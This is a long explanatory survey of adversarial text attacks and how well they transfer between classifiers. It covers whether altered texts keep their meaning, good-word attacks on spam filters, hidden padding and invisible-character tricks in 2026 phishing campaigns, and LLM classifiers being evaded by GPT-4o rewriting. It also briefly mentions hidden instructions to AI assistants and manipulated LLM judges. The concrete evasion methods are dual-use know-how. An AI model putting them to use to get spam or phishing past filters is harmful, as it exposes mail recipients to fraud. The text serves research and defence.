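Training on adversarial texts removed over 40% of the successes on news but only 14% on long reviews. SHIELD made almost no difference on long reviews. Its randomness should hamper a query attack most, because the attacker can no longer tell whether an edit helped or the score changed by chance. SEP-Attack uses no scores from the target while it crafts a text, so the randomness doesn't hinder this step. With ten submissions, the randomness may even help, since each submission is another chance of hitting a weak combination of layers.

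## Do the altered texts still say the same thing?

Altered texts often don't keep their original meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label short reviews as positive or negative. The readers chose the original label for 89% of unaltered reviews, but for only 72% of those altered by nine published attacks.

The main objection to published transfer rates is that the edits may change what the texts mean. If an edit turns praise into criticism, a model is right to change its label, but the experiment counts the change as an error. Zhang and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 and noted that few of the attacks they reviewed took it into account.

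### How changed meaning inflates transfer

In an earlier example, an attack fooled the source model on 600 of 1,000 texts, and 240 of those also fooled the target. Suppose that 120 of the 600 now express the opposite opinion. A competent target will correctly give most of these, say 108, their new label, but the 240 counts them as errors. Of the 480 texts that kept their meaning, 132 fooled the target.

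| Measure | As reported | Texts that kept their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on the source | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 480 / 1,000 = 48% |
| Transfer rate | 240 / 600 = 40% | 132 / 480 = 27.5% |

The reported success rate on the source is 1.25 times too high, and the reported transfer rate is 1.45 times too high. In general:

reported transfer rate = (1 − v) · t + v · c

Here v is the share of source-fooling texts whose correct label really changed, t is the true transfer rate, and c is how often the target follows such a change. The true transfer rate is usually low, while a good model follows most changes of meaning, so c is much larger than t. With v at 20% and c at 90%, the transfer rate is inflated more than the source's success rate whenever t is below 40%. But c won't reach 100%, because models sometimes keep the old label when the meaning has changed. *Generating Content-Preserving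 and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) studies attacks that cause this error.

Texts that fool more models are more likely to have a changed opinion. In the example, the opinion changed in 20% of the texts that fooled the source, but in 45% of those that also fooled the target. If a second target behaved the same way, independently of the first, the share among texts that fooled all three models would be 73%. Real models share weaknesses, so the true figure would be lower, but this check still matters most for attacks crafted on several models, because reversing the opinion is an easy way to make every model change its label.

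*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) selected examples that transferred between models, then had people check the labels. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), that work showed that around 90% of attack-generated texts either change the meaning or divide the annotators. This fits the argument that selecting for transfer makes these problems more common, but the figure alone can't show that it did.

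### "Average" and "mediocre"

Two of the word-swap rules that Yuan and colleagues mined from their ensemble show how hard it is to tell a model's error from a real change in the opinion a text expresses. Both rules apply to positive film reviews. The table gives the PMI values of the words in each rule, which measure how strongly each word is associated with each label.

| Swap | PMI with "positive" | PMI with "negative" |
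|---|---|---|
| average → mediocre | 5.7 → 2.1 | 5.0 → 6.4 |
| web → network | 6.5 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 6.5 |

By these numbers, the second swap is more damaging. But neither "web" nor "network" indicates whether a film is good, so a model that changes its label when one replaces the other has learned a coincidence in the data. "Mediocre" is a criticism, so a model that associates it with negative reviews has learned something about its meaning. Yuan and colleagues describe their rules as "semantics-preserving", but PMI cannot distinguish coincidental associations from those based on meaning.

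Even replacing "average" with "mediocre" can be valid. "The mediocre filmgoer will love it" is odd but still recommends the film, so a model that now labels it negative is wrong. If "a pleasant, average comedy" becomes "a pleasant, mediocre comedy", a reader could fairly change the label too. Researchers therefore have to check the altered texts, not just the list of rules.

Changed labels can't explain all transfer, though. Yuan and colleagues print three altered news stories that fooled all 63 of their models. The edits garble the facts, turning "Nortel Networks" into "Nortel Web" and "President Bush" into "Chairman Bush", but few readers would file the stories under a different topic.

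### Does the meaning survive?

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label that people give it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested the claim about meaning in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues scored 2.70. In one successful TextFooler attack, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

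Morris and colleagues argue that earlier surveys got better results because they asked whether two texts were "similar". Two long texts that differ in a few words look similar even if those words reverse the meaning.

They then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the required similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Some attacks still worked within these limits. For example, BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but switched its label to positive when "film" became "films".

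*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) points out that such strict limits also exclude word swaps that people accept, so the fall in success doesn't measure how many of the original attacks were invalid.

Hauser and colleagues rated single swaps instead. They showed crowd workers 100 swaps from each of four attacks, with the surrounding words, and counted a swap as valid if its average rating was above 5 out of 7 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved). By this test, 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of those from BAE, another attack that uses BERT to suggest words. Most attacks change several words, so they estimated how often every swap in a text would be valid:

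P(valid attack) = Σ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of word swaps that are valid. When q is 0.24, a one-word attack has a 24% chance of being valid and a three-word attack has a 1.4% chance. Overall, an estimated 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning.

The formula assumes that the swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes its estimate of the share of valid attacks too high, because readers are less likely to accept several changes at once. The estimate could also be too low. If half the texts had words with good synonyms (q = 0.48) and the other half had none, the average would still be 0.24, but 5.5% of three-word attacks would be valid, four times the formula's estimate.

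Human ratings also depend on the instructions. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence, so Hauser and colleagues had to add a note and an example to the instructions.

### Does the label survive?

A text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label, and only a changed label inflates the transfer rate, so the figure of 96% to 99% can't be used as v in the formula above. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people directly for the labels of reviews of up to 50 words. The table shows six of the nine attacks they tested. The genetic attack is a faster version of the one by Alzantot and colleagues. CLARE, like BAE and BERT-Attack, uses a language model to suggest words.

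| Attack | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer had altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28% of altered reviews in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the official label on 11% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. TextFooler's result does not differ significantly from the result for unaltered text.

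These figures allow a rough correction to reported transfer rates. If readers recognise a reversed opinion as reliably as an ordinary one, PWWS reversed the opinion in about 18% of its reviews, since (88.8 − 74.8) / (88.8 − 11.2) = 0.18. TextFooler did so in about 4%. With c at 90%, a reported transfer rate of 35% on reviews would mean a true rate of about 23% for PWWS and 33% for TextFooler. This correction doesn't apply to the 35% average that Yuan and colleagues found, because it came from news stories, where a synonym is less likely to change the correct label.

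The weak results for BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack cast more doubt on the high transfer that Liu, Yu and colleagues found on Yelp, because their attack works the same way. Their similarity threshold is only partly reassuring, because BAE also has a strict one, and readers still chose the original label for barely half of the reviews it altered.

The best evidence linking validity to transfer comes from *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020). *Elephant in the Room* proposes that an adversarial text should fool the model, resemble the original, read naturally and keep its label. Crowd workers judged 50 altered Yelp reviews from each of three attacks at their stronger setting, with the option to answer "cannot tell". They judged the sentiment unchanged in 69% of TextFooler's reviews, 57% of HotFlip's and 33% of those from TYC, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement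 words. The figure for unaltered reviews was 86%.

When Xu and colleagues gave the altered texts to BERT, those from TYC transferred best and those from TextFooler worst. TYC also preserved sentiment least, so this result is what the objection predicts. Xu and colleagues instead attribute TextFooler's poor transfer to the fact that it stops altering a text just after the text crosses the source model's decision boundary. The two explanations may both be right. Recalculating the transfer rate for only the reviews that kept their sentiment would have helped to distinguish them.

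### Can software check the meaning?

Most papers rely on automatic checks because human judges are slow and expensive. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that the usual checks on meaning and grammar miss many invalid swaps. These checks are often neural networks themselves, and *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that an altered text may pass because it has fooled the check. Xu and colleagues found that a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences rated jumbled words as very acceptable.

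Large language models do better in at least one recent test. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's judgements with those of two people on 150 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether two texts meant the same, the model scored 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people scored 0.63 with each other, so the model was about as good as a second person. But if "same" and "different" were equally common answers, a kappa of 0.63 means the two people disagreed on 18% of the examples.

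That result may not hold for other attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language models used to judge harmful answers overstated attackers' success and did little better than chance when the attacks or the targeted models changed. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested judges against 15 kinds of manipulation. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that manipulation works much better on text tasks such as translation than on mathematical reasoning.

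A judge that shares the classifier's weaknesses can distort a transfer rate in either direction. If it accepts a reversed opinion as equivalent, the rate comes out too high. If the altered text also causes the judge to err, the judge may wrongly report a change of sentiment, and the researchers will discard a real transfer.

### What a spammer has to preserve

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue against the usual requirement that changes to the text be imperceptible. They say a real attacker's priority is to get past the detector and deliver the harmful message, ideally with few queries, and that small changes and good grammar matter less.

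Chen and colleagues' own attack, ROCKET, misspells words and adds distracting text. For spam, it puts ten ">" signs before the message and 30 after it, because that sign often appears in ordinary email. For abusive comments, it adds the word "peace" 180 times. On tweets averaging 14 words, ROCKET changed about 1,083 characters and TextFooler changed 11. But when annotators rated how much of the abuse survived, from 0 to 2, ROCKET scored 1.98 and TextFooler 0.87. A limit on the number of edits would have ruled out ROCKET, even though it preserved the message better. The ratings covered only abusive comments and fake reviews, so extending the result to spam is an inference.

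Dyrmishi and colleagues object that spam and phishing have to persuade people, and that readers will distrust awkward wording. Chen and colleagues accept that fluent spam gets more responses. But a bulk mailing can still succeed if suspicion reduces the number of replies, since a few may be enough. Readers may also be less likely to notice changes in longer texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) found that synonym swaps in scientific papers were hard to locate even for readers who knew the paper had been altered.

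How to test whether an altered text is valid therefore depends on what its label means. A message is spam because of what its sender wants, so changing "free watch" to "free phone" changes the meaning but leaves it spam. A sentiment label describes the opinion in the text, so replacing one adjective can change which label is correct. A spam rewrite can also fail by losing the link or phone number that the sender needs, even if it reads smoothly. Na and colleagues measured the quality of their altered texts by sentence similarity, fluency and grammar, none of which would reveal that loss.

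### What a transfer test should report

The fix is to add one condition to the transfer rate, namely that readers still give the altered text its original label:

P( G(x′) ≠ y | F(x) = G(x) = y, F(x′) ≠ y and readers label x′ as y )

Readers should see altered and unaltered texts mixed together, without knowing which is which, and should be allowed to answer "cannot tell". For sentiment analysis, they judge what opinion the text expresses. For spam, they judge whether the message could still get a recipient to do what the sender wants. Researchers can report separately how many readers found the message suspicious.

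Readers can label a sample of the texts rather than all of them, provided they sample both those that transferred and those that didn't. In the example at the start of this section, suppose they confirm the original label for 55% of a sample from the 240 transferred texts and for 97% of a sample from the other 360. That gives about 132 valid transfers among 481 valid texts, or 27%. If a paper reports this figure with the raw 40% and the rate at which readers mislabelled unaltered texts, others can see how much of the transfer was real.

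## What have these attacks done to spam filters, in tests and in live mail?

In tests, adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past filters that rely mainly on a message's words. Spammers used similar tricks in millions of emails in 2026, but live mail has other defences. Microsoft flagged over 99% of the messages in one large campaign with checks that did not depend on spotting the trick.

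### Good word attacks

The simplest way to disguise spam is to keep the original text and add words typical of legitimate mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words this takes. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 newer messages.

Both filters add up one weight per word and block the message if the total passes a threshold. A naive Bayes filter gets each weight by counting:

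weight(w) = log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ]

Suppose "prize" occurs in 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail. Its weight is log 10, or about 2.3. If "meeting" occurs in 0.5% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, its weight is −2.3, so adding "meeting" to a message cancels "prize". A maximum-entropy filter, also known as logistic regression, also adds up weights but adjusts them all together to best predict the labels. It missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both blocked the same share of legitimate mail.

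Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored one unit above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback from the filter and has to guess which words will help a message get through. Lowd and Meek tried random dictionary words, the most common words in ordinary English, and words much more common in ordinary English than in spam. Spammers can't easily get legitimate mail, so Lowd and Meek took their ordinary English from public collections, including Reuters news stories from 1987 and posts from 1992 on the discussion network Usenet.

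In an active attack, the spammer tests words on the filter itself:

1. Take one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks. Change the first into the second, one word at a time, until the filter blocks it.
2. Add a dictionary word to this barely blocked message. If the filter now passes it, the word is a good word.
3. Repeat with other words until the list is long enough.

A more thorough version also ranks the good words by testing which of them can outweigh known spam words. The table shows how many words a spammer needs to get half of the blocked spam through.

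| Words added | Test messages sent | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | 0 | never enough | never enough |
| Commonest words on Usenet | 0 | 898 | 845 |
| High ratio to spam, Reuters news | 0 | 112 | 735 |
| High ratio to spam, written English | 0 | 133 | 305 |
| High ratio to spam, spoken English | 0 | 159 | 256 |
| High ratio to spam, Usenet | 0 | 257 | 149 |
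| First good words found by testing | 3,083 to 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Best good words found by testing | 61,982 to 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

Random words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Active attacks needed far fewer words than passive ones, especially against the maximum-entropy filter. That filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, but it gave some words very large weights. Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, almost two-thirds of the required distance, while the strongest in naive Bayes had a weight of −0.13.

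Building the best lists took over 60,000 test messages. Lowd and Meek consider that reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach ten million people, but not for one attacking a filter that protects a thousand accounts.

Lowd and Meek allowed these filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, although some of that mail was probably spam that users had mislabelled. With a limit of 5%, the filters were easier to fool, because a lower limit means a higher threshold for blocking, so a spammer needs to change less to get a message through. A mail service that can't accept losing one real message in twenty would therefore be more exposed than the table suggests, if it relied on these filters alone.

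Passive attacks worked against naive Bayes, with 112 to 257 words, when the spammer chose the words by comparing ordinary English with spam. Two later accounts seem to disagree about whether passive attacks worked, but both are right because they describe different word lists. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) wrote that Lowd and Meek had found passive attacks with random or common words ineffective. He also reported that words chosen by comparing ordinary English with spam worked, but he didn't include them among the passive attacks. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) wrote that as few as 150 guessed words could disguise the average spam message.

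The comparison with spam works because a naive Bayes weight is also a ratio of two word frequencies, so the spammer is in effect building a crude naive Bayes filter from public text and attacking that one. Lowd and Meek point out that the same calculation on the filter's own training data could give its exact weights. News stories from 1987 were a poor substitute for Hotmail's mail in 2004, but they were good enough for the attack to work. In neural network terms, this was a transfer attack with a table of word counts as the source model.

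### Do the same words work on other filters?

Lowd and Meek tested every guessed word list on both filters. Each list helped against both, but their ranking was reversed between the two. Reuters was the best source of words against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, and Usenet was the opposite. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use would have done best with spoken English, which needed at most 256 words against either filter.

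One likely reason is that the Usenet list contained only very common words. The maximum-entropy filter's training discouraged large weights, especially for rare words, because the filter had little evidence about them. Naive Bayes can give a rare word a large weight after a handful of messages.

Lowd and Meek showed that guessed words carry over between the two filters. They did not check whether the short, efficient lists from active attacks, which find words by testing one filter, also work against the other.

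Jorgensen and colleagues tested one word list on more filters. They ranked the words in 36,674 emails by how much more often each occurred in legitimate mail than in spam, and kept the top 1,000. They padded half of the spam messages with up to 500 of these words each. The table gives the share of all spam that three filters caught, with each filter set so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam. The last column is an estimate for the padded messages alone, assuming that the filters caught the untouched half as often as before.

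| Filter | Caught without padding | Caught with 500 words in half the spam | Padded messages caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 15% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% | 8% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 2% |

The list defeated all three filters almost completely, although the filters used only about 50 of the 500 added words. This is good evidence that filters trained on the same mail share good words. It is weaker evidence that an outside spammer could defeat the filters this way, because Jorgensen and colleagues drew the list from the whole collection, including the messages they used for training and testing.

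Padding works because innocent words offset suspicious ones. When Jorgensen and colleagues changed the logistic regression filter to score the two groups separately, padding reduced the share of spam it caught only from 96.3% to 92.7%.

They also describe a 2005 test by Webb and colleagues on about a million emails. Pasting parts of legitimate messages into spam cut the accuracy of four filters from as much as 98% to between 50% and 75%. The attack used no source model or word list, so it depended only on the fact that all the filters counted legitimate text in a message's favour.

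Good words that get spam past one filter do not always work against another. Wittel and Wu found in 2004, according to Graham-Cumming, that adding 50 common English words could get a spam message past the filter SpamBayes, but not past another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test emails had very little header information, such as the sender and route, which most filters of this type also use. The result may therefore exaggerate how easily a complete SpamBayes filter would have failed.

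Two filters that are equally accurate on ordinary mail can also differ in how well they resist attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes such a case, in which logistic regression resisted added good words better than a support vector machine did. Jorgensen and colleagues also found logistic regression more resistant than a support vector machine.

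Personal filters are another obstacle to these attacks. Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian spam filtering, argued in 2002 that the best good words are different for each recipient, such as the names of friends or terms from work. A spammer can't guess these words from news stories. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all users, so their results apply more to a provider's shared filter than to one trained on a single person's inbox.

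Good words also become less effective once a filter is retrained on spam that contains them. Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words from their active lists to each blocked message, which got 63% to 87% of the spam past the naive Bayes filter and nearly all of it past the maximum entropy filter. After they retrained the filters on such messages, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack, so a spammer who keeps using the same list gives the filter more examples to learn from.

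### Words chosen on one classifier and tried on others

Later studies chose the words with a source model and tried them on different kinds of classifier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Email Content against Machine Learning Based Spam Email Detection*, introduced the method, and Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Email Generation against Spam Detection Models through Feature Perturbation*, tested it more widely. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, explain how it works:

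1. Train a support vector machine on labelled mail, giving it a number for each word that reflects how often the word occurs in the message and how rare it is elsewhere.
2. Adjust those numbers for a spam message, in small steps, until the classifier labels it legitimate.
3. List the words whose numbers changed most, and keep only those that never occur in spam.
4. Add these "magic words" to real spam messages.

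Step 4 is necessary because the spammer can send only text, not adjusted numbers. Cheng and colleagues used a support vector machine to find the words, then tried them on a decision tree, logistic regression, a small neural network and an ensemble of the three. Tang and Li report that the attack worked on every model. Their summary gives no success rates, so we can't tell from it how often the words transferred.

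*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes a similar result for text messages. Words chosen to fool a naive Bayes filter also disrupted logistic regression, a decision tree and a support vector machine. Adding a single word significantly reduced the naive Bayes filter's accuracy.

Tang and Li then tried the magic words on filters built from BERT and GPT-2, and concluded that these were vulnerable too. But the filters read only the first 32 word pieces of each message, so magic words at the start could have pushed most of the spam out of the input. In that case, almost any legitimate text would have worked, and choosing the words on the support vector machine would have mattered little. Placing the words later in the message is a better test, provided they still fall within the first 32 pieces.

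### Six neural filters

In the broadest recent comparison, Hotoğlu and colleagues trained five neural filters from scratch: an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention layer that gives some words more influence, a CNN, a transformer and a plain "dense" network. Their sixth filter was DistilBERT. They used three public email collections, SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007, which range in size from about 9,000 to 75,000 messages.

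To choose which words to change, the researchers recorded the LSTM's spam score for each word on its own. They then changed high-scoring words in spam and low-scoring words in legitimate mail. They used the same scores to attack all six filters, so the experiment works as a transfer test with the LSTM as the source model. The table shows the filters' accuracy on the Enron mail, in percent.

| Filter | No attack | Words deleted | Words replaced with synonyms | Letters inserted | Neighbouring letters swapped |
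|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (source) | 98.6 | 65.4 | 96.3 | 64.4 | 85.1 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 80.5 | 97.4 | 79.9 | 89.8 |
| Dense network | 98.4 | 79.6 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 89.8 |
| CNN | 98.9 | 77.6 | 97.1 | 77.1 | 88.4 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 85.4 | 90.1 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 81.3 | 93.8 | 63.7 | 72.7 |

The attack hurt every filter, and deleting words hurt the source model, an LSTM, most. Deletion lowered the LSTM's score by 33 points and the other filters' scores by 12 to 21 points, so 35% to 64% of the drop transferred. This fits the idea that filters trained on the same mail rely on many of the same words.

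For the five filters trained from scratch, inserting letters into a word had almost the same effect as deleting it, with a difference of less than one point in every case. These filters take whole words as input, so a misspelled word probably counts as unknown. DistilBERT splits words into pieces. Inserting letters lowered its score by 34 points, twice as much as deletion, presumably because the pieces of the misspelled word pushed it towards the wrong answer. An attacker who practised on a word-based filter would not have discovered this difference.

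Replacing words with synonyms did little damage, at most 3.5 points. Hotoğlu and colleagues explain that many of the selected words had no listed synonym, so the attack left them unchanged. The small effect is therefore not strong evidence that the filters would resist a more persistent synonym attack such as TextFooler.

It is unclear how much these results would help a spammer, who benefits only when spam gets through. Nearly all the errors fell on one class of mail. When the researchers replaced the chosen words with a marker for "unknown word", the LSTM mislabelled 3,006 of 3,247 messages in that class. The researchers describe these errors as spam that passed as legitimate. But they also report a recall of 99.9% for the LSTM under the same attack, and they define recall as the share of spam that the filter detects. If the recall figure is right, the attack mostly caused the filter to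 block legitimate mail. Accuracy is the safer figure because it counts both kinds of error, but it doesn't show how much spam got through.

The researchers also acknowledge that they could not easily check whether an altered email was still spam. Deleting "free" and "prize" from a message about a free prize, for example, may leave little for the recipient to respond to.

Adding a legitimate sentence to spam left five of the six filters at least 91% accurate. The paper's table gives 59% for the sixth, the CNN, but the text describes all six as highly resilient, so that figure may be a mistake. One sentence is far less padding than the 112 words that naive Bayes required, so the result doesn't show how the filters would handle a longer passage.

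Finally, Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. The five filters trained from scratch labelled only 32% to 46% of them correctly, while random guessing would get about half right. By the paper's recall figures, these filters caught 6% to 8% of the spam. DistilBERT caught 98%, but it also marked more than half of the legitimate emails as spam. The test involved no source model. The filters were trained on mail that was almost twenty years old or older, and they might have misclassified modern human-written emails just as often.

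In the word and character tests, the source and target models were trained on the same data, which no outside spammer can arrange. When Na and colleagues trained the source model on one collection and attacked a BERT filter trained on another, at most 5.1% of messages got through. The transfer between these six filters is therefore closer to a best case for the attacker.

### A million emails with hidden stories

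In July 2026, the security company Barracuda described padding of this kind in live mail. Its *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April that promised rewards, points or gift cards from well-known kinds of shops. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away personal details.

Each email contained a short, urgent message and a large amount of harmless text, such as random stories and project notes. The filler repeated words like "puppy", "training" and "book" to outweigh words like "rewards" and "expires". In one of Barracuda's illustrations, a 400-word story surrounds a 20-word message.

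The recipient never sees the story. An email is a small web page, and its code can tell the mail program not to display part of the text. The spammers used several methods at once, in case a filter recognised one of them:

- shrinking the visible area around the story to nothing
- setting the height of its lines to zero
- moving the text about 10,000 pixels to the left of the screen

The emails could also contain invisible text inside a phrase. If random letters in a font of size zero are inserted into "Your password expired", the phrase still looks normal on screen, but a program searching the email's code for it won't find it.

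Hiding the words removes a major drawback of the original good word attack, in which Lowd and Meek's spammer had to put 100 or more irrelevant words where the recipient might notice them. Hidden text can be as long as the spammer likes, and a language model can write a different story for every email. This variety also makes retraining the filter less useful, because the same list of words doesn't keep recurring.

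The million emails are only those Barracuda detected. The company does not report how many reached an inbox, or how often the same emails would have got through without the padding. It also sells email protection, so it has an interest in showing that older filters fail. The report is good evidence that spammers use hidden padding on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how well the padding works.

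### "Funding" with an invisible character

Microsoft published more detail about a second campaign, which it tracked from February to June 2026. These emails offered business loans and credit, and their senders put an invisible character inside financial words. For example, they put one between "fun" and "ding" in "funding", which still looks normal on screen.

The character comes from a little-used part of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Security researchers had made that part well known by using its characters to hide instructions to AI assistants in ordinary text. Microsoft was searching for such instructions when it found the loan emails, which contained none and used the invisible character only to split words.

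A filter that searches for the exact string "funding" will miss the altered word. Depending on its tokenisation, a neural classifier may receive "fun" and "ding" with an unfamiliar symbol between them instead of the familiar unit "funding". The trick has no effect if the filter first removes invisible characters, which is a form of normalisation.

Microsoft's search found about 21,000 messages with such characters on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The number peaked at 2.37 million on February 26. The emails came almost entirely on weekdays, and the high volume lasted until May 15. The wider campaign began before the spammers adopted the character and continued after they mostly stopped using it.

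Microsoft does not say why they stopped. They may have stopped because the character made the emails easier to catch. Ordinary mail hardly ever contains it, except in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, so a filter that looks for it gets very few false alarms. Looking for a word like "meeting" would not work as well, because ordinary mail often contains it.

### Why fooling the text model may not deliver the message

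A mail service checks much more than the wording of a message. Vakanski (2023), in *AML in Cybersecurity*, describes lists of known spammers as the first level of filtering, before the service applies rules and text classifiers. The main checks are these:

- **Sender reputation.** The service looks up the sending domain and network address, and how earlier mail from them behaved.
- **Authentication.** Three standards, called SPF, DKIM and DMARC, help to establish that a message really comes from the domain it names.
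- **Links.** The service compares web addresses with lists of harmful sites, and may open a link in a sealed-off environment to see what it does.
- **Image reading.** The service makes a picture of the message as the recipient would see it and extracts the text from the picture.
- **Text models.** Classifiers score the wording, as in the experiments above.

A service can block a message because of one check or combine the scores from several. For example, it might add three scores and block a message whose total is 3 or more. Whether lowering one score gets the message through then depends on the other two.

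| Check | Ordinary spam | Text model fooled | Text model fooled, trusted sender and link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Links | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sender reputation | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 7 | 4 | 1 |

In the middle column, the attack on the text model succeeds completely, but the service still blocks the message. To get through, the spammer also needs a sender and a link that look trustworthy.

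Both campaigns in 2026 tried to get past filters through the way they sent their emails. The emails that Barracuda describes came through hijacked legitimate websites or lookalike domains with working DKIM authentication. Authentication shows that a message comes from a particular domain, but not that the domain's owner is honest. The loan emails went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, which replaces the links in its customers' emails with links to its own tracking pages. The recipient's mail service therefore did not find the spammer's web address in the links.

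Reading the email's text from an image is a direct defense against both tricks. The image shows neither the hidden story nor the invisible character, so the text model receives the same words the recipient sees.

Microsoft reports that filter layers that did not need to detect the invisible characters flagged over 99% of the loan emails. These layers included sender and link reputation, authentication checks, and its spam and phishing models. If that share held on the busiest day, fewer than 24,000 of the 2.37 million messages were caught only by another check or got through.

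The figure covers Microsoft's own system and includes text models among the successful layers, so it doesn't show that other checks made up for failed text models. It is also weak evidence about smaller services that have no image reading and less information about senders. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that invisible characters don't change its own system's verdict on a message, yet the campaign ran through its service for months.

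### Did the spammers use a source model?

Neither company reports any sign that the spammers trained a source model or used one to choose their changes. Both tricks rely on filters reading an email's code instead of what appears on the screen. Many filters do this, so the tricks can work against many of them at once, even if the spammer knows nothing about their classifiers.

An attack crafted on a source model exploits what the classifiers have learned, or failed to learn, from their training mail. A provider can't fix that kind of weakness with one rule, the way it can remove every invisible character.

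The lack of reports is only weak evidence that spammers don't write messages this way. Microsoft found the loan emails by searching for a particular kind of character, but a well-chosen synonym contains no such character to search for. Even an investigator who noticed the synonym could not easily tell whether the spammer had used a model, a word list or their own judgement.

Spammers may also have little need for a source model. Anyone can open an account with a large mail provider, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. Graham-Cumming ran a similar test in 2004, using a tiny remote image that revealed when a message had been opened. After sending 10,000 test emails to one user, he had found a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

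A spammer could also send test messages to a filter and use the results to train a source model. Vakanski describes a 2018 experiment by Sethi and Kantardzic that did this with five kinds of spam classifier. The experiment used a public dataset from 1999 that represents each email by counts of words and characters, so the attack did not have to produce a readable message.

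## Do classifiers built on large language models resist transferred attacks?

Classifiers built on large language models resist altered spelling well, but they resist rewriting much less well. In one test, GPT-4 still caught about 99% of spam text messages after researchers had misspelled the keywords or inserted invisible characters in them. In another, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite spam until GPT-4o labelled it legitimate. This worked for 47% of the messages, and almost all of these also got past a classifier that had not been used in the rewriting.

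### Classifying from an instruction

Developers train a large language model to predict the next token of a text. To use one as a spam filter, they send it an instruction to answer "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail), followed by the message. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If "spam" gets 0.6 and "ham" gets 0.3, it outputs "spam". Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the method requires no labelled mail. In few-shot classification, the instruction also contains a few labelled examples.

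Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer shows it thousands of labelled messages and adjusts its weights until its answers match the labels. Adjusting billions of weights is expensive, so a common method called low-rank adaptation leaves each large weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds 16.8 million numbers, but the developer has to train only about 65,500 if B has eight columns and A has eight rows.

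A model that works from an instruction alone has not learned the accidental patterns shared by filters trained on the same mail, so attacks that exploit those patterns should transfer to it less well. It may still share the patterns that really do indicate spam, since its training text presumably included many advertisements and scams.

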